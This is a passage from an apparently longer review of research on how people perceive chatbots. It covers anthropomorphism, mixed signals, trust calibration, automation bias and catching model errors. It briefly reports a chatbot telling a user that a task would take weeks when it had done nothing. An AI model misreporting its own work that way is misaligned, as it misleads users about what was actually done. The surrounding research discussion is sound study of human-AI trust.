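Expectations also affect what people perceive. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people walked through a forest looking for other beings, though it contained none. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but being told that the chance of meeting one was 5% or 95% had a larger effect. The paper compares the mist to the public debate about whether AI systems are tools or agents. If the comparison is right,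 what people hear about a chatbot beforehand should affect what they think it is.

### Mixed signals from the system

Users often hear contradictory claims about the same system. The company behind the companion app Replika has marketed it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while one of its help pages says that "Replika is not a sentient being". Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, thinks the combination is deliberate, because it attracts users while letting the company deny that Replika is sentient. A user who believes the marketing at one time and the help page at another has inconsistent views that both came from the company.

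The products also give users evidence for conflicting views. A chatbot may write a good letter and then invent a reference, and companies can replace the language model behind a product without changing the product's name. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, explain how companion systems can mislead users who observe them accurately. A companion may send a good-morning message because a timer has prompted the model to write one. It may seem to have grown closer to a user because the system stores facts about her in a file and gives them to the model with each new message. Anyone with access to that file could quickly edit it and change how close the companion seems. The user is right that the companion's behaviour has changed, but wrong if she concludes that the model missed her or that knowing her has changed the model.

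A chatbot's manner also changes with the subject. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a simulated user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. They counted instances of 14 human-like behaviours, including expressions of empathy and claims to have a body. These were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less frequent in those about careers or general planning. For nine of the 14, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening exchange. Once a chatbot had behaved in a human-like way, it was more likely to do so again in its next reply. The woman's chatbot may therefore have acted more like a confidant when she asked about her marriage, in which case her view of it changed partly because its behaviour did.

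To see whether such behaviour changes people's views, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had instructed one version to show many human-like behaviours and the other to show few. Afterwards they took two measures:

| Measure | What participants did | Human-like version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
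| Explicit | Rated the chatbot's human-likeness on a five-point scale | 4 on average | 3.25 on average |
| Implicit | Described the chatbot in a short paragraph, which software scored with the pronoun method that Cheng and colleagues applied to metaphors | 4 times as likely to frame it as human as non-human (median) | 3 times as likely (median) |

This is good evidence that a system's behaviour can change how people see it, but the effect was much clearer in the ratings than in the written descriptions. The reported statistics imply that a random person from the human-like group gave a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 71% of the time. The figure for the written descriptions is about 52%, assuming the researchers scored all of them.

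The experiment does not show that people hold two conflicting views at once. Both measures moved in the same direction, and group averages cannot show whether someone who rated the chatbot as mechanical then described it as a person. The implicit measure also differs from the one in the Jeopardy! study, because someone writing a paragraph has plenty of time to reconsider, while the students in that study had half a second.

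### What people mean by "the chatbot is conscious"

Even a sincere-sounding statement can mislead researchers about what a person believes. Recent surveys have found that most participants say ChatGPT is conscious, although most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are. Peters argues that people who say this may have at least ten different attitudes. They differ in how committed the person is to saying it or to treating it as true, in whether the attitude is a belief at all, and in whether it is pathological. The order is approximate, running from weak commitment to strong:

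| Attitude | Why the person says it | Do they treat it as true? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | To gain something, such as customers | No |
| Conformist affirmation | It seems to be the expected answer, for example in a survey | No |
| Allegiance affirmation | To show loyalty to a group, such as a fan forum | No |
| Imaginative affirmation | To make the conversation more enjoyable | Only in imagination |
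| Acceptance | As a working assumption, perhaps as a precaution | In decisions, without believing it |
| In-between belief | They sincerely say they believe it, but their automatic associations point the other way | Partly |
| Unbiased belief | It seems to fit the evidence they have | Yes, until better evidence comes along |
| Biased belief | They want it to be true and explain away objections | Yes, as long as they can still justify it to themselves |
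| Non-bizarre delusion | They have a fixed, implausible conviction that disrupts their life | Yes, whatever the evidence |
| Bizarre delusion | It belongs to a fantastical set of beliefs, for instance that the AI is a god | Yes, whatever the evidence |

Suppose three people say, "My chatbot cares about me." Peters would count this as an indirect claim of consciousness, since caring normally involves feeling something. The first person enjoys role-play and drops the idea when he closes the app. The second has never used a chatbot before and believes it, because only people have ever talked to her like this. The third has heard the technical explanation many times and replies that the experts don't understand her chatbot as she does.

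Suppose the chatbot recommends that all three people put their savings into a particular fund. The man in the role-play may look the fund up, as he would if he had read about it on a website. The new user may not, because she believes the chatbot cares about her, but a clear explanation could change her mind. The third person may take the same explanation as an attack on a friend. All three would give the same answers on a survey, but their risk of losing the money differs greatly.

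Beliefs don't perfectly predict behaviour either. Someone who merely accepts as a precaution that chatbots might be conscious could be more reluctant to delete one than someone who half believes it. Peters also allows for unconscious attitudes that contradict what people say. His example is a user much like P20, who denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one.

Peters built the taxonomy from work on political surveys, philosophy and psychiatry, without testing it on chatbot users, and some of its categories would be hard to tell apart. To distinguish a biased belief from a delusion, for example, a researcher would need to watch how a person responds to counterevidence over time. Still, the taxonomy suggests why correction sometimes fails. Drawing on the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, Peters notes that someone may be unable to adopt a more accurate belief because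 they can't form it, because giving up the old one would be too painful, or because the alternative makes no sense to them. A lonely user who depends on a companion chatbot may find the old belief too painful to give up, while a newcomer may not understand how something could talk so well without a mind, so the same fact sheet is unlikely to help both.

### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations would be easier to tell apart if researchers put users under time pressure, corrected their beliefs or raised the stakes. Most of the theorists did not make predictions about chatbots in these conditions, so some of the following are inferences from their accounts:

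| Explanation | Under time pressure | After a correction | When stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social habit | Politeness continues | Little change, since people already know it is a machine | Less politeness only if people stop to think |
| Dual process | More human-like judgements | People change what they say more than how they react | More deliberate, mechanical judgements |
| Depiction | Those who are playing along continue | A reminder adds nothing, but a visible fault draws attention to the machine | People step out of the pretence |
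| Loneliness and prediction | Little change unless the system becomes harder to predict | A good explanation reduces the need to guess, but loneliness remains | More human-like judgements if people badly need to predict the system |
| Mixed signals | People follow the most obvious signal | The old view returns if the product keeps suggesting it | Little change unless people look for more evidence |

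Time pressure is the best-supported explanation, although Spatola and colleagues used a memory task instead of a deadline, and pictures of a robot instead of a chatbot. In the experiments in *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people judged from eye movements whether they were interacting with a human. A memory task made them rely more on an automatic cue to humanness when they were interacting naively, but had no effect when they were cooperating with their partner. People's understanding of the interaction may therefore matter as much as how busy they are.

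There is less evidence on correction. Nass and Moon's participants were polite to computers that they knew were machines, which suggests that knowledge alone doesn't remove the habit. Clark and Fischer say in *On depicting social agents* (2023), a reply to critics, that noticing an inconsistency breaks the illusion, as when an actor forgets a line. P33, the student whose chatbot invented a function, changed how much work to hand over after discovering the fault, which is consistent with this account but also with ordinary learning. An experiment could compare the two kinds of correction by telling some users that a chatbot makes things up and letting others catch it doing so.

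Raising the stakes would be the most informative test, because the dual-process and motivational accounts can lead to opposite predictions. If the woman risks a large fine, she may think harder and treat the chatbot as software, or she may become so anxious to know what it will do that she imagines intentions behind its answers. The Jeopardy! study comes closest to such a test, but the students, who were warned that they would have to explain themselves, risked an awkward conversation rather than a fine. A researcher could promise half the users a bonus that they lose if they submit a wrong answer, then record how all the users describe the chatbot and how many of its answers they check.

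## Does switching between views make trust less accurate?

Switching between views makes a user's trust less accurate only when the switches don't match differences in the system's reliability. Suppose a chatbot is more reliable on tax rules than on marriage advice. A user who trusts it as a reference book but doubts it as a confidant then has more accurate trust than a user who trusts it equally on both. If the chatbot is more reliable on marriage advice, the first user's trust is less accurate than the second's. Most of the evidence comes from studies that each cover only part of the question.

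Trust can be accurate in two ways. A person is calibrated on average if her overall trust matches the system's overall accuracy, for example if she expects it to be right 75% of the time and it is. She shows discrimination if she trusts right answers more than wrong ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated on average, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

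### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 50 of a kind it gets right 90% of the time and 50 of a kind it gets right 60% of the time. We expect 5 errors in the first 50 and 20 in the other 50, or 25 in all. In one frame, the user thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and in a more sceptical frame, she thinks it has a 60% chance. She sees 50 answers in each frame, checks only the ones she sees in the sceptical frame, and finds every error in the answers she checks.

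| When she is sceptical | Average trust | Average accuracy | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the less reliable answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20 | 5 |
| With 25 answers of each kind | 0.75 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| With the more reliable answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5 | 20 |

If a survey asked her how often the chatbot is right, she would correctly say 75% in all three cases. She also makes the same number of checks in each. Yet she catches four times as many errors when her frames lead her to trust the chatbot more where it is more reliable as when they do the opposite.

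Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. If *q* is the share of the less reliable answers that she sees in the sceptical frame, the number of errors she catches is

20*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 15*q*

A user who puts 70% of the less reliable answers in the sceptical frame would therefore catch 15.5 of the 25 errors.

A user who never switches, trusts every answer at 0.75 and checks 50 at random also catches 12.5 errors on average. Switching that is unrelated to reliability therefore doesn't reduce the number of errors caught, but it does make each judgement less accurate, because the switching user trusts some answers at 0.9 and others at 0.6 when both groups are right 75% of the time. The steady user misses 7.5 more errors than the user whose frames follow reliability, so making people's views more consistent could make their oversight worse.

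The example assumes that all errors are equally serious and that checking always works, but neither is true of the woman's evening. A mistake on her tax return could lead to a fine, so she may be right to check a tax answer that is 90% likely to be correct before she checks a dinner suggestion that is 60% likely to be.

### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of accuracy. In the main experiments, 301 Americans each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants could not see.

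The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers by how confident someone was in them, then comparing confidence with accuracy within each group. This is stricter than comparing average confidence with average accuracy across all answers. The imaginary user's error would be 0 when her frames follow reliability, 0.15 when they are unrelated to it and 0.30 when they are reversed.

They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If ties count as half, the imaginary user would score 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in the three cases.

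| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were about halfway between the user whose frames follow reliability and the user whose frames are unrelated to it. They also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so a participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions would not explain why participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and newer ones make fewer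 mistakes on questions like these, but a lower error rate doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to spot.

People also trusted an answer less when the explanation began with "I am not sure", and more when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. This matters for frame switching because a chatbot may write more in some kinds of conversation, which could raise the user's trust for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

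Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. With these responses, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The imaginary user can correct any error she looks for, but these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do so and were not allowed to look things up.

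Even a user who could read the model's confidence perfectly would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper on why language models make things up, distinguishes confidence scores that match a model's average error rate from scores that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In one of its illustrations, a model with a well-calibrated confidence score has an error rate of 25%, the same as the chatbot in the example. Lowering that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of the correct ones.

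Telling people how accurate a system is overall helps only in some cases. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people think AI systems are more confident than they are, partly because they already expect the systems to be accurate, and suggests that stating a system's overall accuracy can prevent this. That would correct someone who expected a chatbot to be right 95% of the time, but it wouldn't help the imaginary user, who already knows the figure is 75%.

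### What trust follows

Switching makes trust more accurate only if something about the frame tracks the system's reliability. The woman's frame might do so if she had learned from experience which tasks the chatbot handles badly. But trust also varies with how clever, caring or chatty a system seems, and these are much weaker clues to whether a given answer is right.

Seeming intelligent and seeming to have feelings affect trust in an AI differently. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control how good it was. Participants also rated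 how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, half related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and half to experience, such as fear and happiness.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but did not take its advice more often (−0.10). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that ChatGPT more easily persuades people who think it is conscious.

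All these results are correlations across people who each gave one set of ratings, so they cannot show that the woman would follow a chatbot less readily at times when she sees it as a caring friend. Colombatto and colleagues point out that the capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence for relationship advice, so her question about her marriage could produce the opposite pattern to a question about Colombia's population.

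The same data give a rough idea of how well participants told good advice from bad. Their own first answers were right 63% of the time, and the advice was right 62% of the time. Each question had only two options, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because the two were about equally accurate, about half of the conflicting advice was correct. Participants switched to the conflicting advice 58% of the time, and their final accuracy was still 63%. These averages suggest that they accepted about 60% of the correct conflicting advice and 57% of the incorrect. People who received more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more often. The task seems never to have shown participants the right answers, so they had little to learn from.

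Experiments on conversational style come closer to changing the frame itself. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information in reply. One false claim was that ginger could beat chemotherapy as a cancer treatment, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The replies varied in how conversational they were, and people found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

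Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A machine's inability to detect emotions is a fair reason to doubt its advice on a marriage, but little reason to doubt its factual claims about chemotherapy. The conversational style seems to have removed a general doubt that had been protecting people from specific errors, even though that doubt wasn't about factual accuracy.

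The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check before continuing, and others could choose whether to click it. The icon alone made no difference, and only people who clicked became more sceptical. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

Every reply in the experiment was false, so it could show only that a conversational style raises trust in wrong answers. If the style raises trust in right answers equally, it worsens average calibration but not users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a mixture of true and false replies. Whatever the result, style is unlikely to correlate with reliability in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues found that chatbots behaved in the most human-like way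 in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users can rarely look up the right answer afterwards.

Messages from outside the conversation can also shift trust, sometimes usefully. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a short video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*).

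Users often say their trust depends on how much the answer matters and how much they know about the subject. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 3% of respondents expressed unrestricted trust in language models. One said that trust "depends on the situation" and that they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. This is direct evidence that one person's trust varies by task, but it is self-reported, and the survey did not measure how accurate the models' answers were.

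The respondent's policy is a sensible way to decide what to check, since mistakes on important questions do more harm and mistakes on unfamiliar subjects are harder to notice. But it is a poor guide to accuracy, because a chatbot doesn't become worse at tax law when the user has more money at stake, and it may be most accurate on the subjects she knows least about.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

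Most people haven't checked enough answers to know how often a chatbot is right about each subject, so they generalize from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

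For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change how well people expected it to do on the other. A small language model trained to predict these changes predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that people would treat some subjects as related, so that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect their expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a sitcom would not affect their expectations about arithmetic.

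These are reasonable guesses about a human student, but they were wrong about the language models of the time. For example, people who saw Llama 2 keep track of which players had swapped positions in a football match became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but failed to say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, when one of them had stabbed somebody.

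Vafa and colleagues then estimated what would happen if people used each model only for questions they expected it to get right. They scored eight models on how well each one's performance matched people's expectations, and varied how heavily a wrong answer counted, which determined how sure users needed to be before relying on a model. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) when users needed to be only 50% sure and the worst (0.379) when they needed to be 99% sure, although the best score at 99% was only 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, because a few impressive answers lead people to expect success where the model still fails.

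The differences at the 99% level are small, and the human expectations came from the trained predictor, so the ranking of these 2023 models matters less now than the mechanism. A more capable model can produce worse results if its extra abilities lead people to misjudge what else it can do. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model do calculus and trusts it with all of mathematics will get more wrong answers than a user who relies on the first model only for arithmetic.

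*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that are highly competent in some areas and make many errors in neighbouring ones, so that a small change in phrasing can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Such a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't tell which kind of area they are in. Frames such as "reference book" and "confidant" are much too coarse to help them tell. The woman might be right to trust the chatbot on tax and still have no way of knowing that it is reliable on home offices but unreliable on home offices in a rented flat.

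Comparing AI with people may lead to a particular error. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people treat a failure at something humans find easy, or a success at something humans find hard, as strong evidence about an AI's overall performance. In laboratory experiments, this distorted their beliefs and could lead them to adopt AI when they shouldn't, or reject it when it would have helped. A person who regards the system as a calculator may be less prone to this error, since people don't usually take a calculator's ability to do long division as evidence that it can write a letter. An experiment would be needed to test whether changing how people view the system reduces the error.

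People's beliefs about a source can also affect how much they learn from its record. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 900 participants in which identical sequences of successes and failures were attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they believed it belonged to a human. If something similar happens with chatbots, a run of good answers would increase the woman's trust more while she sees the chatbot as a friend than while she sees it as software. Her trust could then differ between the two views even if the chatbot were equally accurate in both. But the experiment varied how the source was labelled, and a chatbot that seems human for ten minutes may not have the same effect as an actual human forecaster.

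### When an update makes a good mental model wrong

A user who has learned exactly where a system fails can still end up trusting it too much or too little if the system changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor's view of the system hasn't changed, her general opinion of it may now be too low, while she trusts it too much for elderly patients, the cases where she relies on it most.

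The test was a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. The workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also spend time to get an answer that was certain to be correct, but this earned nothing.

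Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who knew exactly when to accept would earn 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%, which added only 0.2 cents per object for a worker who also knew all the new errors. Under these rules, knowing when Marvin is wrong is worth far more than a small increase in accuracy.

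Some workers' scores improved after an update that only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Others received an equally accurate update that introduced new kinds of error. They had to discover these errors by losing money on them, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved.

Harmful updates can easily arise by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on real data, giving the second 25 times as many examples as the first, and counted how many of the first's correct predictions the second also got right. For one type of classifier, used to predict deaths in hospital, the second version was more accurate overall but kept only 40% of the first's correct predictions. The researchers could raise this share by penalizing new errors during training, and the first increases reduced accuracy only slightly.

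Chatbot users are in a harder position than the workers in the game, who received feedback after every round. Users may not notice a chatbot's errors, or a change to the model behind it, for months.

Later evidence suggests that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. In an experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected the moves of a software agent that had to collect coloured balls in a grid and avoid lava. The agent then changed its behaviour in response, sometimes for the worse. Some participants were only told that it had changed. Others watched the old and new versions play side by side, then chose which to keep. They watched them on the same board, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

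The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, but people were still biased towards thinking it had helped. Those who saw the board with the biggest difference were best at noticing when it hadn't helped. Participants may have been especially hopeful because the update was a response to their own corrections, which is rarely true when a company replaces a chatbot's model. However, Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which users often kept trusting systems whose performance had dropped after an update.

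Choosing the most revealing board was easy because the game had a score. A company doing the same for a chatbot would need to know which of its users' questions the new model answers worse, and many of those questions have no agreed answer. Behaviour can also drift within a single long conversation, even without an update. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that displays of a model's internal activity help users judge when this happens.

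## Do mistaken or shifting views make errors harder to notice?

A mistaken view of a chatbot can make some of its errors harder to notice, but few experiments have examined this directly. Nobody appears to have tested whether people miss more errors when they shift from one view to another. Researchers have more often given people wrong advice and counted how many followed it, without asking what they thought the system was.

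Catching an error takes several steps. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the tax question that she can deduct half her rent, under a rule that doesn't exist. She has to look at the claim critically instead of copying it onto her tax return, notice that something is wrong with it, and then correct it by finding the real rule or leaving the deduction out. She can do all this without recognizing the cause of the error, but knowing the cause helps her decide what to check next. If she wrongly decides that the rule was out of date, she will check the dates of the other rules instead of whether they exist.

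To correct an error, a user has to check the answer, notice the problem and be able to fix it, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. If she checks half of the wrong answers she receives, notices the problem in 60% of those, and can correct 80% of the problems she notices, she will correct only 24% of the errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). The user in the 100-answer example noticed the error in every wrong answer she checked, but real users often miss errors even when they check.

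### What each frame leads people to overlook

People who program with chatbots hold many beliefs that could make them miss errors. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, compiled a catalogue of them. It began at a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled what they had seen in their research and teaching, and the team then added examples from published studies. They count a belief as a misconception if the user thinks a tool can do something it can't, or fails to perceive an important property of it. They did not sort the misconceptions by frame, but several fit one closely:

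| Frame | Misconception | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reference book | If I upload a data file, the chatbot can't make things up about the data | A figure that isn't in the file |
| Person | The chatbot can tell me why it wrote the code this way | Faulty code with a convincing explanation |
| Person | The chatbot tested the code before giving it to me | Code that doesn't run |
| Calculator | The same request always produces the same program | A fault that appears in only some versions |

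Believing that a chatbot reads from a file stops people from checking its figures. They may worry that the file is incomplete, but they have no reason to compare each figure in the answer with the original.

The second belief leads people to check AI output with tests that work better on humans. Some programmers check code only by asking the chatbot to explain it. A human colleague would probably struggle to explain a program that makes no sense, but a language model can fluently explain code that doesn't work, and its explanation need not describe how it arrived at the code. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, warns that people can mistake fluent and socially appropriate wording for accuracy or expertise. Hesitation and clumsy vocabulary often reveal that a human speaker doesn't know the subject, but chatbot answers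 contain few of these signs.

The third belief can also delay checking for a long time. One team member recalled a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask how it was going. A human contractor might well have needed the time, but the chatbot had done nothing since the conversation ended.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator is unlikely to ask it the same question twice, because a calculator would just repeat its answer. But repeating a question can reveal a chatbot's errors, since if two answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. In one study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, students were "alarmed" to find that repeating a request could produce a different program. A user who doesn't expect this may notice the problem but wrongly blame her own typing. Getting the same answer twice is also weaker evidence than she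 might think, since a model can repeat a mistake.

To see whether such beliefs show up in practice, O'Brien and colleagues read 500 conversations about Python programming from a public collection of ChatGPT chats. The version of ChatGPT in these chats could not search the web, open files or run code, but some users seemed to expect it to, for instance when they gave it a web address to read. The team acknowledges that these users may only have been testing what the chatbot could do. The conversations are indirect evidence of people's mental models, and the team did not measure whether users with a misconception missed more errors.

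### What pilots missed

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that aviation researchers described automation bias long before chatbots existed. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to mention (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

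*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to therapists, who may fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. Omissions are especially hard to notice in a chatbot's answer because nothing on the screen shows that something is missing. If the chatbot doesn't mention that the woman must keep receipts, every sentence in its answer can still be true. Someone who sees the chatbot as a reference book may assume it would have listed that requirement.

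Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias and complacency in both experts and beginners, and found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Some operators looked at the right information but did not notice that it contradicted the computer, so a record of where someone looked does not show that they checked the computer's output. These experiments provide a lot of evidence about attention and behaviour, which were their main subject, but little about what people thought the computer was.

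Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots in the 1990s, came closer to measuring mental models. The same autopilot setting can have different effects in different modes. Investigators of a 1992 airliner crash near Strasbourg thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far too steep. Sarter and Woods put experienced airline pilots in a simulator and examined both their understanding of the automation and their flying. The pilots handled routine situations well, but gaps in their mental models caused trouble when something unusual happened and they had little time. The study is direct evidence that a mistaken mental model can impair oversight, although it concerns trained professionals and a very different machine.

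Chatbots also have something like modes. The same text box may or may not have access to web search, memory of earlier conversations or a program that runs code. In another study cited by O'Brien and colleagues, programmers described ChatGPT as searching Google when, according to the logs, web search was off. A programmer who makes this mistake may trust an answer because she thinks it comes from the latest documentation, when the model wrote it from older training data. Like the pilots, she is wrong about the state of the system. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without telling its users, much as an autopilot can change mode without a command from the pilot.

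Frame switching resembles mode confusion less closely, because it happens in the user's head. When the woman switches from asking about her taxes to asking about her marriage, the chatbot's settings may stay the same, so no indicator could show her what had changed. A pilot in the wrong mode can also see from the instruments that the aircraft is descending too fast, if there is time to read them, but if the chatbot gives the woman a false tax rule, she sees no sign of the error until the tax office writes to her.

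The comparison is most useful for questions that belong to two frames. Halfway through the conversation about her marriage, the woman might ask whether she and her husband should file separate tax returns. She would have checked the answer an hour earlier, when she was using the chatbot as a reference book, but now she may accept it as she would a friend's opinion. Shifting views could plausibly make an error harder to notice in this way. To test this, researchers would need to plant the same false statement in both conversations.

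### A chatbot that contradicts itself

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether changing how people view language models affects which of the models' answers people accept. They randomly assigned 604 American adults who used such models no more than once or twice a week to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes. The machine video explained how the models produce text, the tool video described the tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with their own intentions.

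Participants also answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a reply of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious system whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Each participant saw four correct replies and four wrong ones, and two replies in each group contradicted themselves. For example, one reply about Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica, stated that the government had completely banned scuba diving there and then that licensed companies took tourists diving there.

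The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory, and measured how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's replies | Answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| All replies | 75% |
| Consistent | 85% |
| Self-contradictory | 62% |
| Consistent, machine-video group only | 87% |
| Self-contradictory, machine-video group only | 57% |

The videos made no overall difference, with agreement between 74% and 77% in all four groups. But among people who had watched the machine video, agreement fell by 30 percentage points when a reply contradicted itself, compared with 23 points for all participants together. The video seems to have made them more selective without making them more distrustful in general.

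Noticing a contradiction is different from noticing a falsehood. A careful reader of the Port Royal reply can see that its two statements conflict, but can't tell from it which one is true. A false reply can also be consistent. A participant would have to know about echidnas to notice the error in Theta's reply that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs.

Rejecting contradictory replies therefore did not make participants more accurate. They chose the right answer 45% of the time whether Theta's reply was consistent or not. The design of the experiment explains most of this. Suppose that a share *c* of the contradictory replies is correct, and that people accept a share *a* of them without being able to tell which ones are correct. With two possible answers to each question, their accuracy is

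*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

In the experiment *c* was one half, so this comes to 50% whatever the value of *a*. For every wrong answer that people avoid by being sceptical, they also reject a right one. The participants scored slightly below 50% because they accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones (80% against 71%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Outside the laboratory, a contradictory reply is probably more likely to be wrong than right, in which case scepticism would help. If only 30% of such replies were correct, people who accepted 57% of them instead of 62% would be about 2 percentage points more accurate on them. The benefit could be larger if people responded to a contradiction by looking up the answer instead of picking the other one.

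Participants did examine contradictory replies more closely. They spent 77 seconds on questions with contradictory replies, compared with 57 seconds on the others, and wrote a follow-up question for Theta 43% of the time, compared with 22%. False replies had no such effect. When Theta was wrong, participants were slightly more confident in their answers and a little less likely to write a follow-up question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

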